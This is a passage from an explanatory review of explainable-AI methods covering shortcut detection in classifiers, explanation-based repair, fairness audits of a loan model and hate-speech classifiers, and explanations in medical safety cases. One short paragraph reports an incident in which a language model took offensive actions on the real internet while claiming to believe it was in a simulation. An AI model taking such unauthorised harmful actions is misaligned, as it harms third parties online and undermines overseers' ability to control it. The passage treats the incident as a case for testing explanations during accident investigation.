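If one knee X-ray in 200 has a hospital tag and an engineer looks at saliency maps for 20 X-rays chosen at random, the chance that at least one has a tag is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. An engineer who already suspects that the system relies on the tag can choose 20 X-rays that all have one. The engineer also needs to request maps for the diagnosis that the tag supports. If the system uses the tag as evidence of severe arthritis, a map for "healthy" may not highlight it.

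An engineer who doesn't already suspect a fault must also recognise it on seeing it. This is easy when the map highlights a tag, but hard when it highlights something that could plausibly matter, such as the edge of a bone. Some faults don't appear on a map at all. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attributions can miss a network's sensitivity to an object's size or position, or to an image's colours. Attributions also can't highlight something absent, so they would not help if a network treated a missing tag as a sign of health.

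Concept-based explanations have a similar difficulty. Someone has to choose the concepts, and a person who has never thought of hospital tags won't collect images of them.

### How to check a suspected fault

The COVID-19 study and the guidance from Adebayo and colleagues together suggest a procedure:

1. Form a specific hypothesis, such as "this network uses the hospital tag as evidence of arthritis". Good places to look for one are the way the data were collected, the system's mistakes, and any fall in accuracy on data from elsewhere.
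2. Choose inputs that contain the suspected signal, along with similar inputs that don't.
3. Explain the system's output for the answer that the signal is supposed to favour. With a concept-based method, test the signal itself as a concept.
4. Change the signal, leave everything else alone as far as possible, and see whether the decision changes. Make an equally large but irrelevant change for comparison.

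The last step is needed to rule out false alarms. Suppose the saliency maps highlight the tag, and the engineer pastes it onto 200 untagged X-rays that the network had rated healthy. If the network changes its rating to "arthritis" on 176 of them, but on only 6 when a blank patch of the same size is pasted instead, the spurious score is 176 ÷ 200 = 0.88 and the network clearly relies on the tag. If the tag also changes only 6 ratings, the maps were misleading.

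An engineer who already suspects the tag could go straight to the fourth step. The explanation is most useful when the hypothesis is vague. DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to think their networks used some difference between the two sources of X-rays, and the maps gave them specific differences to test.

A different kind of test is better for signals that a map can't show. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models, called detectives, that each specialise in one suspected shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of an X-ray. If a detective can separate the positive cases in a dataset from the negative ones, the shortcut exists in the data. The detectives found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but in none of three collections that medical professionals had curated. A network trained on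 COVIDx could therefore use sharpness or contrast, but the test doesn't show whether any particular network does.

The whole procedure depends on somebody having the right idea at the first step.

### Automating the search

Researchers have tried to make the search depend less on what people think of. An early method, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues segmented their own images this way, they isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and never isolated the stripes or the blur.

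*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates most of the procedure for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and the program checks whether the classifier's predictions shift.

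The researchers tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models they had trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search produced ten patterns, such as a "not" or "never" in the second sentence. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was strongly associated with contradiction in the data. Someone who looked only at the data would have wrongly concluded that both models relied on it.

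The method also passed a test for false alarms. Many words in reviews predict whether the writer's opinion is favourable because they express that opinion. Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 such patterns, and the program classified none as a shortcut. The method's main limitation is that it can't find patterns too complicated for a short piece of code to detect, such as a topic or a style of writing. Rewriting a text to remove one pattern can also change something else in it.

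Similar tools exist for images. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches an image classifier for concepts that the classifier uses to recognise a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. It found that graffiti was used to recognise freight cars, and bird feeders to recognise hummingbirds. *S²COPE* (2026) generates descriptions of concepts from the images themselves. Given 29,967 images of skin lesions, it produced "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had specified that coloured calibration patches often appear beside benign lesions. *SpurLens* (2025) tests models that process both images and text by comparing how well they recognise an object with and without another object in the picture.

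This is real progress, because these tools found signals that nobody had told them to look for. But other researchers already knew about the graffiti, the bird feeders, the coloured patches and many of the text patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts they use. Testing a search on known faults is sensible, but it can't show how many unknown faults the search would miss. People also still have to judge the results. A search of the pneumonia data could find that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but a doctor would have to explain why that is dangerous.

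### Repairing a system through its explanations

Readable models are the easiest to repair. Caruana and colleagues could remove the asthma graph from their model or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Text classifiers that use individual words are nearly as easy to repair. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers to look at explanations of the religion classifier and mark words it should not use. After three rounds, which took a total of under 11 minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

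A neural network has no single part that an engineer can delete. A common approach is to have people mark the relevant region of each training image and to penalise the network when its attributions fall elsewhere:

total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

The network is trained to minimize the total loss. The label loss measures its wrong answers, the explanation loss measures the difference between its attributions and the marked regions, and λ sets the weight of the explanation loss.

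Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that training a network to correct its attributions often fails. The attributions may misdescribe the network's reasoning, so correcting them may not correct the reasoning. The losses for labels and attributions can also conflict. Their method instead alternates between two stages. In the first, the network learns from the labels as usual. In the second, it processes a copy of each image that shows only the marked region, and an added layer learns to make the full image's features resemble those of the copy.

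Researchers trained networks on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then tested the networks on plain triangles and circles to see whether they had learned to use head shape.

| Training drawings | Labels only | Penalty on attributions | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 62% | 77% |
| 100 | 62% | 61% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 82% | 92% |

These results are for equal numbers of foxes and cats. With 1,000 drawings and nine times as many of one animal as the other, the new method had no advantage. The drawings are also far simpler than an X-ray, where it may be hard to mark a region that contains everything relevant. But the approach is attractive because people only have to know the right reason for an answer, so they can correct a network without suspecting the wrong reason it would otherwise have learned.

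Bender and colleagues use counterfactual images, which also let people find a fault without suspecting it first. In one example, a network is trained to recognise blond hair, but few of the blond people in its training data are men. Software alters a photograph of a blond woman until the network no longer classifies the hair as blond, and the result is sometimes a blond man. A person comparing the pictures can see that the hair hasn't changed. The researchers then add the altered picture to the training data with the label "blond" and retrain the network. They report better results than other repair methods on five datasets. People can't easily judge thousands of such pairs, however, so the researchers also use artificial teachers, such as a model trained on data without the spurious signal. A developer who doesn't know what the fault is would rarely have such a model.

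These repairs also depend on how well people correct explanations. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed 713 people blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the face detected by a fictitious image classifier. Participants had six seconds to accept the box or move it, and on average their final box covered 76% of the face in one experiment and 78% in the other. The order in which they saw good and bad boxes made little difference. When the original box was wrong, they covered only 69% of the face in both experiments, so their feedback was least accurate when it was most needed. Participants also knew that the box belonged on the face, whereas correcting a medical system would require people who know where the evidence of disease is.

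After a repair, the developer has to change the signal again and see how the system responds, because a better-looking explanation does not prove that the repair worked. In the skin-lesion study, inserting a coloured patch before the repair caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant lesions that the system had classified correctly. The researchers filtered the training data using the concepts from *S²COPE*, which identified 83.4% of the images with patches, and then retrained the part of the system that classifies the images. Inserting a patch still caused errors 59.9% of the time.

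## Can explanations show that a system discriminates?

Explanations are better at confirming a suspected fault than at revealing an unsuspected one. They ought therefore to help an auditor checking for discrimination, who already knows which attributes, such as ethnicity and sex, should not affect a decision. But people mean several things by "discrimination", and an explanation can establish only some of them.

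### Three questions about the loan model

An auditor may want to know whether a system uses a sensitive attribute, whether it uses a proxy feature, or whether its decisions differ between groups. A proxy feature is an input that stands in for a sensitive attribute because the two are correlated.

Suppose again that half of the bank's applicants belong to an ethnic minority, that 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority live in district A, and that the two groups do not differ in income or debt.

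| Question | Test | Result for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use ethnicity? | Change an applicant's ethnicity and nothing else | No decision changes, because ethnicity is not an input |
| Does it use a proxy for ethnicity? | See which inputs differ between the groups and whether the model uses them | It subtracts 2 points for an address in district A |
| Do outcomes differ? | Compare approval rates | It approves 10% of the minority and 40% of the majority |

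The model approves only people who have a high income and live outside district A. Half of each group has a high income, so the model approves 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the minority and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the majority.

Since ethnicity is not an input, its attribution is zero for every applicant. The bank could truthfully report that zero to an auditor, even though its model approves majority applicants four times as often as others.

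Removing a sensitive attribute from the inputs is known as fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls it ineffective because other inputs contain the same information. A first name on a CV can reveal gender, and so can a person's browsing history, even if no single page would. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that together reveal the attribute. District A is a simple proxy, so it stands out in an attribution. A complex proxy could be spread over fifty inputs, each with an attribution too small to look suspicious.

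Definitions of a proxy also differ. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* discusses one from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the target solely through its association with a group. Suppose that people in district A repay less often because a local factory has closed, whichever group they belong to. Address would then predict repayment independently of group membership, so it would not be a proxy under this definition, even though a rule against district A would still mainly disadvantage the minority. The paper objects that the definition depends on what the model predicts, not on how closely the feature is related to group membership overall. An auditor who reports that a model uses no proxies should therefore state which definition applies.

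### What an explanation adds to the approval rates

The approval rates show a gap but not its cause. Pi (2023) notes in *Beyond XAI* that Shapley values can divide a gap between groups among a model's inputs. For the loan model, income and debt each have an average attribution of 0 in both groups. District contributes −1 for people who live in district A and +1 for everyone else, so its average is −0.6 for the minority and +0.6 for the majority. The average score is −1.1 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority, and district accounts for the whole difference of 1.2 points.

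The bank can see from this what to change. If it removed district from the formula and kept the same pass mark, it would approve everyone with a high income, which is 50% of each group. But the model's test accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%, because the bank measures accuracy against the loan officers' past decisions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the fix had made the model worse.

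The explanation can't show that district A stands for ethnicity, because that fact is not in the weights. Someone has to supply it from data about who lives where. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a formal version of this point. It defines an input as a proxy for a sensitive attribute if, in some context, a person who knows the input can use background knowledge to infer the attribute. If the background knowledge doesn't mention the sensitive attribute, no input is a proxy. The theorem is about logical rules, and the link between district and ethnicity is only statistical, but the practical consequence is similar. An auditor from another country who reads "district −1" has no reason to think of ethnicity, though a local resident might do so immediately.

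The weights also don't show where the penalty came from. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) accepts that explanations can in principle help uncover direct discrimination, but argues that they can't address many other aspects of fairness, including who framed the problem, where the data came from and who is responsible. The bank's decision to train its model on prejudiced loan officers' judgements is an example.

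### Why a low attribution is weak evidence of fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and sorted their claims into seven types, including claims that explanations help people report unfairness, reduce it, or judge it for themselves. They found the literature optimistic and often vague about which kind of fairness an explanation should improve. Some articles treated a low attribution for a sensitive attribute as a guarantee of equal approval rates, but Deck and colleagues argue that a low attribution is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal rates.

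The loan model shows that a small attribution for ethnicity is not sufficient for equal approval rates. It is not necessary either. Suppose that 60% of the majority and 30% of the minority had high incomes. A bank that approved everyone with a high income and no one else would approve the majority twice as often. To make the rates equal, it might have to consider ethnicity and approve some minority applicants with lower incomes. Ethnicity would then have a large attribution even though the approval rates were equal.

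Attributions cannot show whether that would be fair, because this is a moral question. Deck and colleagues point out that people who object to any use of a sensitive attribute often assume, without saying so, that differences between groups result from personal choices. If the differences result from past injustice, ignoring the attribute may preserve them. Their example is an admissions test that only some students can afford to prepare for and retake. The same score can then mean different things in different groups, and a model that uses an applicant's group may predict success at college more accurately and more fairly.

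Testing for discrimination by changing only an applicant's ethnicity has a similar weakness, because it treats ethnicity as unconnected to everything else on the application form. A minority applicant whose ethnicity is changed on the form still lives in district A, so the decision stays the same and the test detects no discrimination.

### Attributions and measured unfairness in hate-speech classifiers

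*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely attributions track one kind of unfairness in language models that classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Such a model is unfair if it judges the same remark differently when it is about Muslims instead of Christians. The researchers used comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion, and excluded those with slurs, since a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

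To measure unfairness, they swapped the identity words in a comment for those of another group and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer changed:

individual unfairness = | confidence for the original − average confidence for the swapped versions |

Suppose a model is 70% confident that a comment about Muslims is toxic, but 55% confident for the version about Christians and 61% for the version about Jews. The average for the other two versions is 58%, so the individual unfairness is 12 percentage points.

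The researchers also calculated an attribution for each identity word, using 16 variants of common methods, and took the largest absolute value in each comment. They then checked whether comments with large attributions also had high individual unfairness. The table gives some of the correlations for race. BERT is an older model that the researchers trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B is a small general-purpose model that they simply asked for a verdict.

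| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (remove the word and see how the output changes), ignoring signs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention (how strongly the model weights the word internally) | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, averaged so that positive and negative parts cancel | 0.06 | 0.06 |

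The best methods were therefore useful for finding biased predictions, though much less so for Qwen3-4B, and some methods were nearly useless. The usual tests of fidelity would not have identified the best methods. Occlusion without signs had the highest correlation for BERT but almost the lowest score for comprehensiveness, the test that removes the words an explanation ranks highest. This supports Shanklin and colleagues' argument that people should choose a test to suit an explanation's purpose.

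Occlusion may have done well because it removes the identity word, which is almost the same experiment as replacing the word to measure unfairness. An auditor who can list the identity words can usually list replacements too, and can then measure the unfairness directly by running the model once more for each group. For this kind of bias, attribution adds little to the direct test, which takes little compute and is easy to interpret.

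Measuring unfairness directly was also better than using attributions for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues compared the original BERT with six versions made less biased by existing methods, and compared four ways of prompting Qwen3-4B. They ranked the candidates by their average attribution on identity words in up to 500 comments, then checked the ranking against the unfairness measured on a separate test set. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring unfairness on the first set of comments, which ranked the Qwen3-4B prompts perfectly. They suggest that the methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, so a model with lower attribution on identity words may not be less biased than one with higher attribution.

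When the researchers tried to rank models by differences in accuracy or error rates between groups, both the attributions and the gaps measured on the first set did no better than chance. So an auditor can't assume that a gap in a few hundred cases will reappear in the next few hundred.

The study also shows that reducing a model's direct use of identity words can widen the gap in outcomes between groups. One method of reducing bias trains BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped. For race, this cut the average individual unfairness, which reflects the model's sensitivity to those words, from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the gap between groups in the share of toxic comments that the model missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

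Attributions were more useful in training, where the researchers penalised the model for large attributions on identity words. This penalty is similar to the explanation loss that developers use to repair other faults. The table gives the results for race when they trained BERT using one version of integrated gradients. They tuned the penalty separately for each measure.

| Measure, in percentage points | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
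|---|---|---|
| Gap in missed toxic comments | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Gap in false alarms | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Gap in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The largest gap shrank greatly and two small ones grew, while overall accuracy fell by one point or less. Across the methods and types of bias, the most consistent improvement was in missed toxic comments. Earlier research had found that such a penalty could make a model less fair. Wang and colleagues think their results were better because they set the penalty's strength by measured unfairness as well as accuracy. So even in this study, the attributions worked only in combination with outcome statistics.

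Penalizing attributions during training might also stop the same attributions from revealing a model's bias. After such training, attention became much worse at identifying biased predictions, especially when the penalty had used attention, but occlusion and most methods based on gradient size still worked. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the method the developer used in training.

The researchers also asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced its answers. It answered yes for 86 of 4,000, and swapping the identity words affected those 86 less than the others.

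The study's main limitation for an auditor is that it tests only direct use. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found hate-speech classifiers biased against African-American English. A comment in that dialect may contain no identity word, so an auditor would have nothing to swap and no obvious word whose attribution to check.

### Clear explanations and irrelevant detail

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) examined what people conclude from explanations, which automatic comparisons don't show. Its 818 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw seven scenarios in which a model recommended approving or refusing a loan, with charts explaining its recommendations. The model used five inputs, including sex, and in a test set it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Six scenarios featured a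 single applicant, and the other compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different recommendations.

The researchers first compared charts from six existing tools. People understood the model better when a chart stated the size and direction of each input's contribution than when they had to work them out. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less, and a statistical analysis suggested that this was because they noticed more bias.

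Three experiments then tested whether the relationship was causal. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| What the researchers changed | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit numbers to a chart of curves | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
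| Used a busier chart instead of a simpler one, for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The second experiment is encouraging because people who saw equally clear charts trusted the fairer model more, so they were not simply suspicious of any model they understood. But the third shows that a designer can make a biased model look fairer without changing it or noticeably reducing people's understanding of it.

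People's opinion of the result had a much larger effect than these. Participants' trust in the model was 1.26 standard deviations higher when they thought it would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them one. The study may also overstate how well people detect bias. One of its questions was whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", and anyone who saw sex on the chart could answer yes without understanding how the model used it. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs.

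Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, found that explanations can instead lead people to support a discriminatory model. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam, which people take to qualify as lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

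The researchers randomly divided 83 people into three groups and asked them to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus the real exam results of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others. Everything on the screen was true, but the researchers deliberately left out measures of feature importance, which would have exposed the model.

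People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with an average of 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also trusted it more than the first group did.

The evidence that the extra detail made the model seem fairer is weaker. The first group rated its fairness towards different races at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, significantly lower than the 4.8 given by the other two groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly, although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people in the first group mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Only three participants in the study partly identified what the model relied on, and nobody fully identified its rule.

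The two studies are compatible because their explanations contained different information. Kaufman and colleagues' charts showed how much sex contributed to each decision, so making them clearer made the bias easier to see. Correll and colleagues' screens omitted the contributions of race and gender, so people could not have learned from them how much the model relied on either. The extra material gave people more reasons to believe in the model and more plausible accounts of its predictions. The busier chart in Kaufman and colleagues' third experiment also lowered perceived bias, which suggests that added detail can distract people even when the relevant number is still shown.

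This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could do so by adding the contributions of race and gender to the fullest screen for the bar-exam model. If participants still trusted the model, the amount of detail would matter more than whether the explanation includes the relevant fact.

Neither study would reassure an auditor of the loan model, because participants could see each person's sex or race on the screen, whereas the bank's explanation includes only a district. Even with a perfectly clear chart of the model's three inputs, the auditor would still have to find out who lives in that district.

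### When outcome statistics should come first

Some of the articles surveyed by Deck and colleagues argue that fairness audits don't need explanations. They are right if the aim is to find out whether outcomes differ between groups. In the bar-exam experiment, the model predicted a pass for 0% of Black men and 100% of everyone else. No participant worked this out from eight examples, but one line of figures would have shown it. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank lends equally to different groups should therefore begin with its approval rates.

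Explanation software has often made discrimination harder to show than it should be. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) tried four tools and techniques on the records behind the COMPAS controversy. None let the user mark an attribute as sensitive and see how it affected performance, and only one compared accuracy between groups.

A gap in approval rates still needs interpretation, because the groups may differ in ways that matter to a lender. The auditor should therefore compare similar applicants next. Among the bank's applicants with high incomes, the model approves 20% of the minority and 80% of the majority, so income does not explain the gap. An attribution is then useful because it points the auditor to the district. With data on who lives there, the auditor can ask the bank to show that the address predicts repayment and that no alternative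 less harmful to the minority would work as well. After any change to the model, the bank has to measure the rates again.

Auditors need to know who belongs to which group to calculate outcome statistics, but lenders may not record ethnicity. Auditors then often infer it, which can make the measured gap too large or too small. If an auditor assumed that everyone in district A belonged to the minority and everyone else to the majority, the loan model would appear to approve 0% of the minority and 50% of the majority, a gap of 50 percentage points when the true gap is 30.

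The same assumption could also hide a gap. Suppose another lender has 100 applicants in district A, 80 of them from the minority, and 100 elsewhere, 20 of them from the minority. It approves 20 people in each area, all from the majority. The approval rate is 20% in both areas, so the auditor would find no gap, although the lender approves 40% of the majority and nobody from the minority. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves more generally that a model can be fair to inferred groups without being fair to the real ones.

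Equal approval rates across groups don't rule out direct discrimination. A bank could refuse minority applicants at one branch and majority applicants at another and still approve the same share of each group overall. To detect this, an auditor has to change the sensitive attribute in individual applications or read the model's rule.

A refused applicant sees only one decision and has no approval rates to compare. An explanation may be the only evidence the applicant gets, and the bank usually chooses it. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment which found that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfair treatment, because it attracts the fewest complaints. Even if the bank sent the first applicant a truthful list of attributions, the applicant would need the approval rates for both groups to see that the bank's rule shuts out most of the minority.

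## What can explanations add to the case that a system is safe?

An auditor needs approval rates and local knowledge, as well as an explanation, to show that a lender discriminates. Showing that a system is safe takes a wider range of evidence, which engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power organise into a safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) defines a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in its context of use. The developer can use it to decide whether to release the system. Outsiders can use it to check that decision, as Barrett (2026) points out in an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case.

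### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes relevant facts, and an argument connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a hospital claims that a model rarely advises doctors to take patients off a ventilator too early. Its evidence is that the model made few such errors on 5,000 past patients. Its argument is that those patients resemble the ones it will treat. If the new patients are much older, the test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim.

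In a conventional project, engineers write a specification, work out which hazards could injure someone, and add requirements that make each hazard less likely or less harmful. They can then test the system against each requirement. This method is harder to apply to learned systems because nobody writes down everything they should do. Delseny and colleagues give the example of pedestrian detection, where the training images have to replace a definition that nobody can write. In medicine, developers often aim to outperform human doctors, but Jia and colleagues note that doctors' performance varies and that they may disagree about the best treatment.

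Large language models add further difficulties. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what these models can do only after training them, and that a supplier may change a model after its user has completed the safety case.

As Doshi-Velez and Kim argued, explanations can partly make up for what a specification omits. Doctors who can't write a complete rule for taking patients off a ventilator may still recognise a bad reason for doing so.

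### From data collection to accident investigation

Jia and colleagues find a use for explanations at almost every stage of a system's life. When developers collect data, they can pick out prototypes, or typical cases, to see what kinds of patient a large dataset contains. When choosing an algorithm, they should prefer a readable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one. During training, they can look for the cases that most influenced a wrong prediction, because those cases may be mislabelled. Before deployment, doctors can check whether the model relies on sensible factors, and hospital managers and regulators can take the results into account. Developers must produce new explanations whenever they update the model.

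Explanations may also be useful after an accident. Ward notes in *Interpretability requirements* that some projects need to explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, while others can't tolerate even one accident and need to predict the system's behaviour in advance. Delseny and colleagues add that investigators need to know both what caused a failure and in which other situations it would occur. Those situations are hard to identify for a learned system because they depend on the training process rather than an engineer's design.

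Investigators also have to test the explanations they receive. In 2026 Anthropic investigated an incident in which its language model Claude Mythos 5 took offensive actions on the real internet. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions, so the supposed belief can't be the whole explanation.

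### A model that advises when to remove a breathing tube

Patients who can't breathe unaided may need a machine that supplies air through a tube in the windpipe. If doctors remove the tube (extubation) too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but leaving it in too long causes needless discomfort and prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. Jia and colleagues built a safety argument around a single requirement, that the "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely".

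Jia and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, to train models that predict from 25 inputs whether a patient will be ready within the next hour. They compared six models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who is ready above a randomly chosen patient who is not. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, logistic regression 0.827 and a decision tree 0.808. They chose the network and accepted that they would need post hoc explanations. They did not try the newer kind of readable model that Caruana and colleagues had used for pneumonia, which might have narrowed the gap.

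Jia and colleagues used the first explanations to decide what data to train on. Some patients in the records had their breathing tube removed, but doctors had to put it back within 48 hours. A model trained on these patients may learn to recommend removing the tube too early. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without, and found only a slight difference in accuracy. They then picked a test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed removals correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

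To find out why, they estimated how much each training case *z* had affected the error on the test case *t*:

influence of *z* on *t* = −∇L(*t*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the network's error on a case, and ∇L gives the direction in which changing the network's weights would increase that error fastest. H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights. A positive result means that counting *z* more heavily in training would make the prediction for *t* worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients with failed removals, and Jia and colleagues excluded all such patients from the training data.

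This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from one patient, and three out of 15 is a high proportion only if failed removals make up much less than a fifth of the training data. A drawback of excluding them is that the network never learns from patients whose readiness doctors may have misjudged.

Next, Jia and colleagues ranked the inputs by importance with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares a network's response to a patient with its response to a reference input. The five most important inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the fraction of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Clinicians could compare this ranking with their own knowledge and with a published checklist, which requires, for example, that patients be cooperative and free of pain. Jia and colleagues prefer rankings to extracted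 rules for this purpose because clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules.

Doctors control the ventilator's mode and the sedatives, and may change both when preparing to remove the tube. The network could therefore have learned to recognise these preparations instead of the patient's readiness. The same inputs would probably still rank highest, so the checklist can't reveal this weakness in the ranking.

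The last explanations were counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman. The network gave her a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that she should stay on the ventilator. Jia and colleagues generated three altered versions of her data that scored below 0.5. Each changed at least five inputs, and all three included a lower pressure setting, a different ventilator mode and a successful trial of breathing unaided. The researchers took the number of changes as a sign of robustness, meaning that a small error in the data would not reverse the prediction. But finding three alternatives doesn't prove that none exists with fewer changes.

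The table shows how far the evidence supports each claim in the safety argument.

| Claim | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The data are suitable | None in this argument | Left open |
| The choice of algorithm weighed performance against explainability | Scores of six models | Supported |
| Training reflected the safety requirement | Influential training cases | Partial |
| The software is correctly built | None in this argument | Left open |
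| The network relies on clinically valid factors | Ranking of inputs, published research, clinicians' opinions | Supported, if the ranking is faithful |
| The network is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs many more patients |

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't establish safety by themselves. One reason is that fidelity is hard to achieve and measure. Another is that an explanation describes what a model does without showing whether it should do it, so clinicians have to make that judgement. Jia and colleagues add that a model like theirs would often need clinical trials before a hospital could use it.

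### The right explanation for the right reader

In the ventilation argument, clinicians have to understand the explanations before they can judge the model. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a reusable argument for showing that the explanations can be understood. Its main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. To support this claim, a developer has to show that the method gives the right kind of explanation and is faithful enough to the model, and that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time, in the right setting and in a format they understand. A doctor in the clinic may need an explanation of every prediction a diagnostic system makes, while a self-driving car's decisions may need to be explained only after an incident.

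Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system for eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Eye specialists work in the same two steps, so they can follow the system's logic and compare the map with the scan, even though they can't read either network. The second network receives only the map, which also provides a safeguard. A stray mark on the scan can't affect the diagnosis unless it changes the map. But specialists can't see how the second network gets from the map to the diagnosis, so "sufficiently interpretable" is too strong a description if they need to check that step.

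Ward warns in related guidance, *Interpretability techniques*, that some methods produce explanations too technical for most people, including doctors. The pattern requires developers to address this problem but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

A self-contained explanation makes the argument shorter. Suppose the hospital shows a doctor only the score of 0.93 and the first list of five changed inputs. The safety case then has to assume that the doctor knows several things: that 0.93 means the patient should stay on the ventilator and not that she is 93% ready to come off it, that all five changes go together, and that they are not recommendations. The hospital could write this instead:

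> The model predicts that this patient still needs the ventilator, because her score is 0.93 and any score above 0.5 means "keep ventilating". The score would have been 0.44 with all five of these changes: a successful breathing trial, another ventilator mode, a pressure setting of 5 instead of 10, a breathing rate of 26 instead of 24, and an arterial oxygen pressure of 108 instead of 124. This describes the model's behaviour and is not advice on treatment.

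The safety case no longer has to assume that doctors know these things already. The hospital still has to test the text on some of its doctors, but that is easier than showing that everyone who uses the model has learned to interpret the raw output and remembers how. The rest of the argument is unchanged, because the explanation must still be faithful and the doctors' judgement must still be sound. (Whether doctors notice a system's errors in practice is a separate question.)

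### Sensible reasons and rare failures

Suppose doctors review explanations of 100 randomly chosen predictions and find every reason sensible. If 3% of all predictions had bad reasons, the chance that none would appear in the sample is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The review therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3% of predictions have bad reasons. A unit that makes hourly predictions for 20 ventilated patients makes 480 a day, and 3% of those is about 14. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, doctors would have to review about 30,000 explanations without finding a bad one.

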